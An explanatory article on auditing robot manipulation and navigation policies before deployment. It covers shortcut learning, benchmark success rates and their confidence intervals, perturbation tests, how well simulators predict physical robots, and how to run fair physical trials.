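# Auditing robot perception and navigation models before deployment: task tests and interpretability

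## What is audited and what an audit has to show

Many robots now run on large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Engineers call a trained model that maps sensor data and instructions to actions a policy. Auditing a policy means gathering evidence about what it will do, and why, before it is deployed to steer a cart through a hospital, for example, or lift cups in someone's kitchen. Testers run the task, repeat it under altered conditions, and examine the computation inside the network, which researchers call interpretability.

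### The models

Five kinds of model come up for audit, and they differ mainly in what counts as the goal.

An instruction-following navigator uses a written route description to move through a building, a task researchers call vision-and-language navigation (VLN). One current example is Robostral Navigate, from the French company Mistral AI. The sample instruction in the company's *Introducing Robostral Navigate* is to leave a lobby, go down a corridor into a supply room, and stop facing the second shelf. The robot has one ordinary colour camera and no depth sensor.

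Other navigation models receive less information. An object-search model receives the name of an object to find, and a point-goal model receives a position. The survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, covers an example of each. Uni-NaVid, trained on 3.6 million simulated samples, searches for objects, follows instructions and people, and answers questions about its surroundings. OmniVLA, trained on about 10,000 hours of navigation data, accepts a goal as a position, an image, a sentence or a combination of these.

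Visual navigation models steer from images and need no language. ViNT was trained on more than 100 hours of real driving on eight robot platforms, and in its basic form it drives toward the place shown in a goal photograph. Its successor, NoMaD, can hide the goal from the network during a run, so one policy can both explore and travel to a target.

The usual design for handling objects is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a vision-language model, which is a network pretrained on images paired with text. OpenVLA, for example, has seven billion parameters and learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. A typical test instruction is to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. Kadam and Parsa also call navigation models VLAs, and a few recent models, such as Qwen-VLA, both handle objects and navigate. Most VLAs are still manipulation models, so "VLA" below means a manipulation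 model unless otherwise noted.

Some vision-language models do not control a robot's motors directly. They supply a planner with spatial reasoning and with grounding, which links a word or phrase to the right object, place or direction in the scene. One example is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, specialises in pointing, spatial reasoning, reading gauges and detecting whether a task has succeeded. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that developers can register a VLA or a navigation program as a tool for it to call. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a 2026 review, notes that vision-language models have trouble tying everyday commands to concrete locations and poses, and that they depend on a separate policy to act. An audit of a robot that uses such a model therefore has to cover at least two models and the hand-over between them.

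### From camera image to movement

Kadam and Parsa write a policy as π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), the probability of a short sequence of future actions Aₜ given the camera images Iₜ, the instruction ℓₜ, and the robot's joint and gripper readings qₜ at time t. Navigation policies usually omit qₜ and add earlier images.

*Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model turns an instruction and camera images into movement targets, as in the supply-room errand. A vision encoder turns each camera frame into a series of tokens, which are lists of numbers. The software adds these after the instruction's tokens, frame by frame, so the input contains both the instruction and the history of the trip. A vision-language model with eight billion parameters processes the whole sequence and, every two seconds, outputs up to five numbers, (u, v, Δx, Δy, Δθ). The pair (u,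 v) marks a pixel in the current view, the furthest visible point on the route. Δx and Δy give the same destination as a displacement, and Δθ gives the turn the robot should have made on arrival. The model omits the pixel when the destination is out of view, for example when the robot must turn around.

A second, much smaller network with 121 million parameters receives this waypoint, the frame used to compute it, the newest frame, and the robot's height and radius. It produces a path for the next second. A controller specific to the robot converts the path into motor commands 100 times a second.

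The model turns the words "supply room" into a pixel that marks the robot's next waypoint. In a conventional navigation program, an engineer can open the array that stores the map and the variable that stores the destination, but this model has neither. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning techniques, describes the competence of such models as sitting in frozen weights, where older methods had an inspectable program. An engineer can read the waypoint, but it shows only where the robot will go next. A network that has identified the supply room could output the same pixel as one that tends to head for the nearest open door.

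In manipulation models the mixing goes further. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA places the image patches before the instruction, then generates its action as a string of tokens, as a language model generates words. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, image and instruction tokens exchange information in both directions, and an attached "action expert" turns the result into continuous movement. In both models, each layer updates the numbers for one token using the numbers for others. After a few layers, the values that began as a patch of table may also carry traces of the instruction, with no label marking which part is the goal.

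Some designs produce an intermediate output that an auditor can read. π0.5 can write a subtask in text before it acts, and other systems draw the gripper's intended path on the image. But these outputs also come from a network, and the robot's movement may not match them.

### The right can for the wrong reason

Suppose a robot has to fetch a can of tomatoes, and in every training demonstration the can stood to the left of the sink. One policy identifies the can by its label, while another grasps whatever is to the left of the sink. In a test kitchen with the same layout, both fetch the tomatoes every time and get the same score. If someone later puts bleach in that spot, the second policy will fetch the bleach instead.

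The second policy has learned a shortcut, a cue that works on the training or test data but is not what the task requires. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that a network picks up such a cue because it is simpler to learn than the intended rule. In robot data, a task easily becomes tied to one scene, camera position or trajectory, and collecting more data helps only if it adds the missing variation.

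*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits an observation into u, the feature that should determine the action (such as the shape and pose of the object), and v, a feature that accompanied it in training (such as a background texture). A policy that does not use v as a shortcut satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that changing v while u stays fixed does not change the probability of any action a. If u and v always occur together in the test set, no number of test runs can check this equation, because the test never varies one without the other.

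Checking whether a policy follows its instruction or a background cue requires a test that separates the two. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes such a test on a real robot arm. The training data came in two batches, one with a banana and one with a watermelon. Each batch had its own camera viewpoint and background, with a yellow tablecloth in only one of them. The experimenters then put both fruits on the table and asked for the one that had never appeared in that setting, running ten trials per condition. A policy that had learned to associate the tablecloth with one fruit would reach for the wrong one.

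The concern also applies outside contrived set-ups. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark but 0% on a variant that moved the objects slightly from their training positions.

Navigation has the same difficulty, and it can arise in more ways. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) points out that a navigator can trace the same path by using the landmarks in its instruction, by exploiting a correlation from training, or by using one input to make up for information missing from another. Three of the four models studied have nearly the same reported success rate, about 65% on a standard benchmark, although they differ in how they sample past images, how they reason and what movements they can choose.

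A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in a simulator or on a robot. Rollouts are closed loop, meaning each action changes what the camera shows next, so small errors can build up or cancel out. In an open-loop test, the examiner feeds the model recorded inputs and scores its predictions without carrying them out. For part of their study, Makowski and colleagues sampled 200 recorded decision points and marked by hand the image regions that mattered for each choice. Open-loop tests let the examiner study single decisions closely, but a model that predicts well on recordings may still fail when its own mistakes lead to situations the recordings don't cover.

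### Four claims, each with its own evidence

A success rate means little without knowing what was measured. It helps to treat an audit as a set of claims about a specific robot, place and use, and to ask for separate evidence for each claim. These specifics are easy to neglect. Majumdar and colleagues report that Robostral Navigate has a success rate of 77.4% in unseen buildings and was trained on 2.4 million trajectories, while Mistral AI's announcement of a model with the same name gives 76.6% and about 400,000 trajectories. An auditor would have to find out which version the robot will use.

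An audit's statement should also describe the test used. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, describe a robot benchmark as a combination of scenes, physical rules, task templates, success conditions and scoring scripts, and each of these limits what conclusions a result can support.

Four claims recur in what follows, and the supply-room robot can serve for all of them.

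*It completes the task.* Testers run the whole task many times and count how many runs meet a completion criterion (the next section covers the statistics of how many runs are enough). The result depends on the criterion. The benchmark behind the 77.4% counts an episode as a success if the agent stops within three metres of the goal, which in a supply room could leave it facing the wrong shelf. For that benchmark, Majumdar and colleagues also used the simulator's pathfinder to move between waypoints, so the figure measures the large model's choice of waypoints and does not test the small network and controller that would drive a real robot.

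An audit has to show that the robot still does its task under the changes one should expect. Testers check this with perturbation tests, which rerun a task after a controlled change to the scene, the sensors or the instruction. Robostral Navigate scores only two points lower in unfamiliar simulated buildings than in familiar ones, which is decent evidence that it can handle new floor plans but doesn't show whether it can handle a smeared lens. Its developers also ran the same weights on two quite different robots, but the paper gives no success rate for either. Physical Intelligence warns that some of its released manipulation models for a two-armed platform may be quite sensitive to the robot's set-up, though its staff did get them working on a new station.

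*It succeeds for the right reasons.* A buyer might fairly ask why this matters if the robot passes every test. It matters because nobody can test every arrangement of a building, and confidence about the untested ones rests on some belief about what the policy responds to. Swapping the cans is one way to test that belief. Others look inside, or at least at the link between input and output:

- Spatial questions and linear probes. Testers ask the model where things are, or train a simple classifier to read a fact such as "the door is on the left" from its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input.
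- Attribution maps, which score each image region or word by how much it affected the output.
- Interventions. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, a knockout blocks part of the computation, and steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, each time to see whether behaviour changes. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features, can suggest where to intervene.

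These methods do not provide equally strong evidence. Shi and colleagues observe that studying what a network encodes does not establish whether the network uses that information to choose an action. For example, a probe can detect a door from the network's activations even if the policy ignores the door.

*Its failures are tolerable.* Two robots that each fail one time in seven pose different risks if one stops and waits when it fails and the other drives into people. The Robostral paper reports final distance to the goal, success, whether the path ever came near the goal, and path efficiency, but no measure of collisions. Kadam and Parsa cite a navigation system, AsyncVLA, whose developers included collisions in the success criterion. It reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials. An audit would still need to establish what happened in the other 15%. Evidence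 that a robot's failures are tolerable comes from sorting them by their consequences, from monitors that try to predict a failure from internal signals while the robot is running, and from the incident records of robots already in service.

Finally, someone has to combine the audit's findings into an argument for or against release. Engineers call this argument a safety case when it is structured and backed by evidence.

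### Who can open which models

The methods an outsider can use depend on what the developer has released. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes between open-weight and closed language models, and the same distinction applies to robots. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. A closed model takes input through an interface, processes it with a hidden procedure that may involve several components, and returns an output.

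As of late 2026, a fair number of manipulation models are open in this sense. They include OpenVLA and SmolVLA, whose 450 million parameters fit on a consumer graphics card. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a three-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Physical Intelligence's *openpi* repository provides π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. An outsider can in principle apply every method listed above to these models. The VLA-Trace study, for example, used only publicly available models.

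Most commercial systems give outsiders no access to their internals. Any developer can send images, video, audio or text to Gemini Robotics ER 2, but Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* page lists text as the only output. A tester can check whether the model points at the right can, but has no activations to probe or patch. Google's VLA for running on the robot itself is harder to access, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* page gives its status as "trusted testers". Mistral offers no weights for Robostral Navigate in its announcement and invites interested readers to talk to the team. Outside evidence about such models is therefore largely behavioural, and anything about internal computation has to come from the developer or from an auditor with special access.

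Most published work on the insides of robot policies is about models that anyone can download, which are often not the ones a company is about to ship. A finding about a downloadable model is at best weak evidence about the shipped one. For example, Physical Intelligence published a newer model, π0.7, in April 2026, but in August the latest model on the openpi list was still π0.5.

Even with open weights, an auditor needs to know which features occurred together in the training data to guess which shortcuts a policy may have learned. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers describe that data in incompatible units or do not quantify it at all. The later GR00T versions have release notes but no paper. An auditor can inspect every weight in such a network without learning whether a can always stood in the same place in the demonstrations.

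## Whole-task trials in simulators and on robots

Most published success rates come from simulators, where a run takes few resources and every policy can start from the same positions. Manipulation papers usually report scores on LIBERO, and navigation papers on Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments (R2R-CE).

### LIBERO for manipulation

LIBERO simulates a robot arm at a table of household objects. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study how knowledge carries over when a robot learns one task after another, so most of its task groups, called suites, vary one thing at a time. In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate but must find the right bowl from a description such as "next to the ramekin". The Object suite changes the item that goes into the basket. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their positions but changes the job, for example from opening a drawer to putting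 a wine bottle on a rack. The Long suite has jobs with several steps. Each suite has ten tasks, and according to *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), each task comes with 50 successful demonstrations to train on.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NF-VLA*, ran the usual 50 episodes (the benchmarks' word for rollouts) of each of the 40 tasks, 2,000 in all. Each episode of a task starts from a different stored arrangement of the scene. The simulator checks a goal predicate, a true-or-false condition such as "the bowl is on the plate". The episode counts as a success if the condition becomes true before time runs out, regardless of how the arm achieved it.

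In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded what happened during each run and marked it as unsafe if, for example, a contact force passed 200 newtons, an object that had no part in the task moved more than 5 mm, or the gripper tilted its load more than 15 degrees in transit. Each of the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. The limits are strict, since few people would mind a neighbouring cup shifting by 6 mm, and the simulated scenes contain no people, so these percentages are not injury rates. But they show that a policy can handle objects roughly and still have a high success rate.

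LIBERO scores have risen close to the ceiling. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports an average of 76.5% for OpenVLA and 97.4% for its own policy. (Kadam and Parsa's figure above 90% for OpenVLA probably refers to a different fine-tuning of the model.) Deng and colleagues report 98.35%, and *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at 98.5%. The choice of laboratory can now matter as much as the choice of model. π0.5 scored 96.6% in the runs by Fan and colleagues and 97.1% in those of *ActionCache* (2026), a difference of 0.5 points, while the two leading models differ by only 0.15. The test also uses the same forty tasks as the training demonstrations. The next section covers LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two variants that change the scenes.

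An average over forty tasks can hide a weak one, so a buyer needs the results for each task. Deng and colleagues had 33 failures, and 11 of them came from two tasks with drawers, which made the failure rate 11% on those two tasks and about 1% on the rest. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of policy on two different vision-language models and tested both versions on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The averages were 85.52% and 85.50%, but on the task of pressing a bell in an uncluttered scene, one version succeeded 57% of the time and the other 15%.

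### R2R-CE for navigation

R2R-CE tests instruction-following navigation in simulated copies of real buildings. The agent can move forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees or stop. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which has 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings not used in training and allows at most 500 actions per episode. Success again means stopping within three metres of the goal.

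The success rate ignores the route the agent took. A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), gives less credit for a detour:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. For example, an agent runs three episodes that each have a shortest path of 10 m. It succeeds after 10 m in the first and after 20 m in the second, but stops in the wrong room in the third. Its success rate is 67%, and its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%.

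Efficient-VLN v2, an eight-billion-parameter model, has the best of the published results that Karim and colleagues compiled, with a success rate of 73.2% and an SPL of 65.0%. Their own two-billion-parameter model, AlphaNav, reaches 53.3% and 49.3%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of about 90% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, but under easier conditions, since the model could consult notes it had prepared from training material and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. *SparseNav* (2026) warns that results from different papers cannot be ranked directly, because they are not controlled reruns and differ in episodes, underlying models and training data.

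The simulated body also makes navigation easier. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), the R2R-CE agent has a radius of 10 cm and may slide along obstacles. It can slide past a door frame with no direct penalty, where a physical robot could get stuck or break something. A related benchmark, RxR-CE, uses a radius of 18 cm and forbids sliding.

A low success rate can also come from different faults, such as getting lost or stopping in the wrong place. In one trained copy of AlphaNav, 32.9% of episodes ended with a stop more than five metres from the goal. When Karim and colleagues replaced the model's stop decisions with perfect ones and left its steering unchanged, success rose from 53.6% to 72.5%. An auditor would want to separate these faults because a delivery robot that gets lost may still be carrying its load when someone finds it, while one that stops in the wrong room may unload there.

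### How precise a success rate is

Deng and colleagues counted 1,967 successes in 2,000 episodes. A fresh set of episodes would give a slightly different count, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of plausible true rates. Fan and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which also behaves sensibly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent runs, its limits are

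(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 1,967 out of 2,000, the interval runs from 97.7% to 98.8%, so LingBot-VA's 98.5% is well inside it. Physical trials are usually far fewer. A robot that succeeds 17 times in 18 has an observed rate of 94%, but its interval runs from 74% to 99%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but benchmark episodes are not. If a policy confuses two doors in one building, it will probably fail on many of the routes through that building. Karim and colleagues therefore resampled whole buildings instead of single episodes, and their 95% interval for the 53.3% figure runs from 47.1% to 58.8%. Treating all 1,839 episodes as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly 51% to 56%. About 280 independent episodes would produce an interval as wide as theirs. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling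 Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) resamples the 40 LIBERO tasks for the same reason.

Results also vary between training runs. Karim and colleagues trained AlphaNav three times with different random seeds and got 53.6%, 51.8% and 54.5%. An auditor who tests the exact weights that will ship can ignore this variation, but it matters when the only evidence is a paper about a model from a different training run.

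### How many clean runs a safety claim needs

Intervals for success rates are often good enough for comparing policies. Harm rates are harder to estimate, because a tolerable rate may be so low that no harmful event occurs during the test. If each run has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. So after n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

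For a robot that makes 200 runs a day, the rule works out as follows.

| Clean, independent runs | 95% upper bound per run | Harmful events the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.3 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

A robot could thus complete a LIBERO-sized test without a harmful event and still cause one every three or four days in service. Establishing an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful event, or 150 days of work for this robot. If one harmful event happens during the trial, the same bound takes about 47,400 runs in total.

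Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release whether autonomous cars are as safe as human drivers, and that developers need other kinds of evidence. Robot developers also retrain their policies often, and the old policy's clean record counts as evidence for the new one only if someone can argue that the change did not matter.

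Repeated runs of the same few tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per task, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. LIBERO has 2,000 episodes, with 50 per task. If ρ is only 0.1, they are equivalent to about 340 independent runs, and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 0.15% to about 0.9%. If each task either always causes harm or never does, the 2,000 episodes amount to 40 observations, and the bound is about 7%. Even these bounds hold only for tasks like the ones in the test. More runs of the bowl-and-plate tasks would not show what the arm does when a child reaches across the table.

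### Five navigation models on two robots

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five visual navigation models on two physical robots. The models were ViNT, NoMaD, the older and simpler GNM, and the newer NaviBridger and CrossFormer. One robot, Bunker, is a tracked vehicle with no collision avoidance of its own. The other, Spot, is a four-legged robot whose built-in controller prevents collisions.

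The team chose five settings: a short corridor, a staircase, a 28-metre loop through an office, a route past several similar doorways, and a snowy car park. An operator first drove each route by hand while the robot's camera recorded it. The models then had to follow a sequence of images from that recording through to the final image. Each model made three to ten runs in each setting where the team tested it, and a run ended at the first collision. The table gives the indoor results for Bunker.

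| Model | Corridor, runs with a collision | Office loop, runs with a collision | Office loop, mean distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 9.5 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 3.5 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 7.2 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 17.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested |

In the corridor, NoMaD hit something on every run, yet it finished on average only 56 cm from the goal. A success rule based only on distance, such as finishing within one metre of the goal, would have given it a perfect score. Distance travelled also matters when comparing collisions in the office. NaviBridger's runs there averaged under 11 metres, with about one collision every 12 metres, while ViNT had one collision in about 325 metres.

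The models also signalled arrival in the wrong place. On the doorway route, the robot had to pass two open doors and enter the third. NoMaD signalled arrival in all five runs, on average 8 metres short of the goal, and CrossFormer did the same with more than 10 metres to go. Spot's controller ruled out collisions on this route, so these errors came from confusing similar-looking places, and collision avoidance would not fix them. In the snow, ViNT signalled arrival in all three runs, on average 10 metres short, while GNM ended about a metre from the goal.

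Ten runs in the office are enough to show that ViNT collides less often than NaviBridger, since the 95% interval for the collision rate is 2% to 40% for ViNT and 60% to 98% for NaviBridger. They don't separate ViNT from GNM, whose interval is 24% to 76%. Three corridor runs without a collision are weak evidence of a low collision rate, because a robot that crashes in more than half its runs could still complete three without crashing. Guerrier and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too few collisions and recoveries, and that the quality of a model's image encoder matters more than the complexity of its design. Both ideas are plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for this study to test either.

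### How well a simulator predicts the robot

Physical runs are slow to collect, so an auditor will want to rely on simulation and needs to know how well simulated scores predict physical ones. The usual check is to run several policies both in a simulator and on a robot, then compute the correlation between the two sets of success rates. SIMPLER, a 2024 project, did this with simulated copies of two common robot set-ups, matching the simulated camera images and arm movements to the real ones, and reported a strong correlation with physical results.

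Newer projects try to make it easier to copy real scenes into simulation. PolaRiS (2026) builds simulated scenes from video scans of real ones. Other developers replace the physics simulator with a learned world model, a network that generates the next camera images from the robot's actions. Google DeepMind used its Veo video model this way to compare versions of its Gemini Robotics policies. A world model can cover scenes that nobody has built by hand, but because its physics is learned, it may show a grasp succeeding that would fail on a physical robot.

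Success rates in a simulator can correlate perfectly with those on the robot and still be far too high. Suppose three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in a simulator, and 60%, 50% and 40% on the robot. The correlation is 1, but every simulated score is 30 points too high. The simulator could be used to choose between the policies, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough. These studies also tend to compare few policies, which makes the correlation itself uncertain. With five policies, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99. A correlation between success rates also doesn't measure the risk of harms too rare to have occurred in either set of runs.

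The GPT-6 Astra study gives a recent indication of where simulated and physical results diverge. In simulation, the model passed 95% on variants of LIBERO. On physical robots, it succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, which its testers describe as matching simulation. It did worse on other physical tasks, succeeding in 2 of 4 attempts at folding cloth on one arm, 9 of 23 trials of navigation and search, and none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. These figures do not measure the simulators' error alone, because the physical trials used other tasks and gave the model no demonstrations. But some of the causes are clearly physical. A simulator pauses while the model computes its next move, whereas on a humanoid robot the computing took up about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation trial lasted over an hour. Repeated attempts, which are harmless in simulation,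 set off protective stops on the robots, and one hand had to stop after reaching 62 °C.

An auditor can therefore rely more on simulated results for tasks with rigid objects and slow movements, but tasks that involve cloth or tight fits, or that depend on timing, have to be tested on the robot.

### Running a fair trial on a robot

Physical trials are open to a bias that simulated ones avoid, because people set them up and judge them. An operator who hopes the new policy will do better may place the cup a little closer to the gripper, or count a doubtful grasp as a success. Three precautions help reduce this bias.

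One way to compare policies is to choose starting positions at random and give every policy the same ones. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) does this for four tabletop tasks, with ten trials per task. Matching the positions makes a small sample more informative, because differences in their difficulty no longer add noise to the comparison.

The second precaution is blinding. The person who resets the scene and scores the run should not know which policy is running. RoboArena, a 2025 project across seven universities, is built on blind comparisons. An evaluator picks a task, runs two unnamed policies one after the other and records which did better, and the project combines these results into a ranking. The scenes are far more varied than one laboratory could arrange. But a ranking, like a correlation, is not enough for a release decision, because the best policy may still fail too often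 for the job.

The last precaution is to fix in advance when the trial will stop. Testers often look at results as they come in and are tempted to stop when the new policy is ahead. If they apply an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

A sequential test allows for such looks. Suppose the developer claims a success rate of 90%, and the auditor would reject the policy at 70%. In the statistician Abraham Wald's version, each success adds some weight to the 90% claim, and each failure removes as much as four or five successes add. With error rates of about 5% on both sides, twelve successes in a row are enough to accept the claim, and three failures in a row are enough to reject it. Mixed results take longer. Stopping early saves meaningful time when each run takes an hour, but a claim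 that harm occurs in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 still needs tens of thousands of runs without harm.

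## Tests that change the scene, the sensors or the instruction

LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects almost where they were in the demonstrations, so a policy that only replays practised movements could score well. Perturbation tests can expose such a policy. Testers change one factor at a time, such as the lighting or the wording of the instruction, and compare the success rate with that of ordinary runs.

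Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) match every changed run with an unchanged one that has the same task, random seed and starting arrangement. They report the two success rates, the difference in percentage points, and the ratio. For example, π0.5 falls from 97.0% to 62.7% across all the changes, a loss of 34.3 points and a ratio of 64.6%. The ratio can mislead on its own, because a policy that falls from 10% to 9% has a ratio of 90% but fails 91% of the changed runs.

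### Two kinds of change

Some changes in a test should alter what the robot does, and others should not. A robot told to pick up a can of tomatoes should still pick it up if someone dims the lights or says "grab" instead of "pick up". It should act differently if someone asks for the bleach, as should a navigation robot told to turn right instead of left. Moving the can should also change what the robot does, because the arm has to reach a different place even though the goal is the same.

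A policy should behave the same when its instruction is paraphrased, but differently when the instruction names a different object. An auditor who wants to know whether a policy follows instructions needs to test both. A policy that ignores its instruction and always fetches the tomatoes will pass every paraphrase test and appear to understand language well, but it will fail when the instruction names the bleach.

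### LIBERO-PRO and memorised movements

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed four aspects of LIBERO: the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instruction, and the surroundings. They either paraphrased the instruction or replaced it with one for a different task. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The fall from above 90% to 0% mentioned earlier came when they moved the objects or changed the task. New colours and paraphrases lowered scores much less.

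Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised movements and layouts. Their evidence includes a task in which the arm must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still fetched the dressing. The empty-spot test is the strongest evidence. Nobody had trained the policy to refuse, so it could have taken the soup as a poor substitute for the dressing, but substitution can't explain why the gripper closed where there was no object.

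The results for moved objects are also consistent with memorisation. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator length units from its usual place, and the rate for π0.5 did so at about 0.4. But π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs in the Goal suite with positions changed, where the other two scored zero, so memorisation describes π0.5 less well than the other two.

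An overall LIBERO-PRO score combines results from different kinds of change, so it can hide failure on some of them. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on the benchmark's leaderboard but solves none of the tests with moved objects or new tasks. The best earlier model, π0.5, scores 0.53 overall but averages only 0.11 on those tests.

Some of the zeros may also come from the way testers ran the benchmark. On the leaderboard, π0.5 averages 0.01 on the changed tasks. It averaged 0.26 in an independent rerun that gave it the instruction stored with each changed task. If a tester changes the goal but still sends the old instruction, a policy that follows instructions will fail. An auditor should check which instruction the policy received before concluding from a low score that it ignores instructions.

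### Instructions that conflict with the scene

A more direct way to test whether a robot follows instructions is to give it a different task in a familiar scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO scenes in *When Vision Overrides Language*, for example using an object that had only been part of the background in training. They recorded how often the arm followed the new instruction and how often it did the original training task instead.

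OpenVLA-OFT, a later fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the old one in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. The high rate of completing the old task suggests that the policies were acting on the scene instead of the instruction. The low success rate on the requested tasks is weaker evidence, because those tasks could have been too hard, especially since some used objects the policies had not seen in fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues also counted how often the gripper touched the requested object, which takes less skill than completing the task. π0.5 did so in 30.8% of runs.

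They then removed the object the policy had trained on and repeated the new instructions. The average success rate across three models doubled from 20% to 40%. The policies could do many of these tasks, but had failed some of them because the familiar object was there. This suggests that a kitchen robot is most likely to fetch the wrong item when the usual item is also in view.

These policies do seem to use the instruction, but only when the scene does not determine the task. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2% in the Object suite but only 10.0% in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. A policy that always did the same one of those ten tasks would also score 10%. π0.5 averaged 51.7% without instructions, and a later section examines its internals.

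### LIBERO-Plus and the profile behind an average

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a much larger set of changes, with 10,030 tasks that cover seven factors and their 21 components. In their initial tests of ten models, changing the camera's viewpoint lowered scores by an average of 62 points, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by 60. The average drop was 40 points for image noise, about 30 each for object layout and lighting, 25 for rewording the instruction, and 23 for background textures.

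This ranking depends on how much the test changes each factor. The camera changes include doubling its distance from the scene and swinging it around by 15 to 75 degrees, far more than an accidental bump would move it. A site can also control some factors, for example by bolting down the camera, so the factor that causes the largest drop is not always the one that matters most to a buyer.

Rewording the instructions lowered success in Fei and colleagues' tests, so their figures don't quite support their claim that models tend to ignore language completely. In both their tests and those of Fang and colleagues, blank instructions barely lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Object suite. But Fei and colleagues report a large loss only in the Long suite, while Fang and colleagues found the largest loss in the Goal suite. When Fei and colleagues changed the requested object, for example from alphabet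 soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero.

Newer models do better on this benchmark. Ma and colleagues trained a policy called ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. It scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. The table compares its results with three sets of results from Fei and colleagues. The third column shows the model from the second column after Fei and colleagues trained it further on changed scenes.

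| Factor changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training | The same, trained on changed scenes | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.8% |
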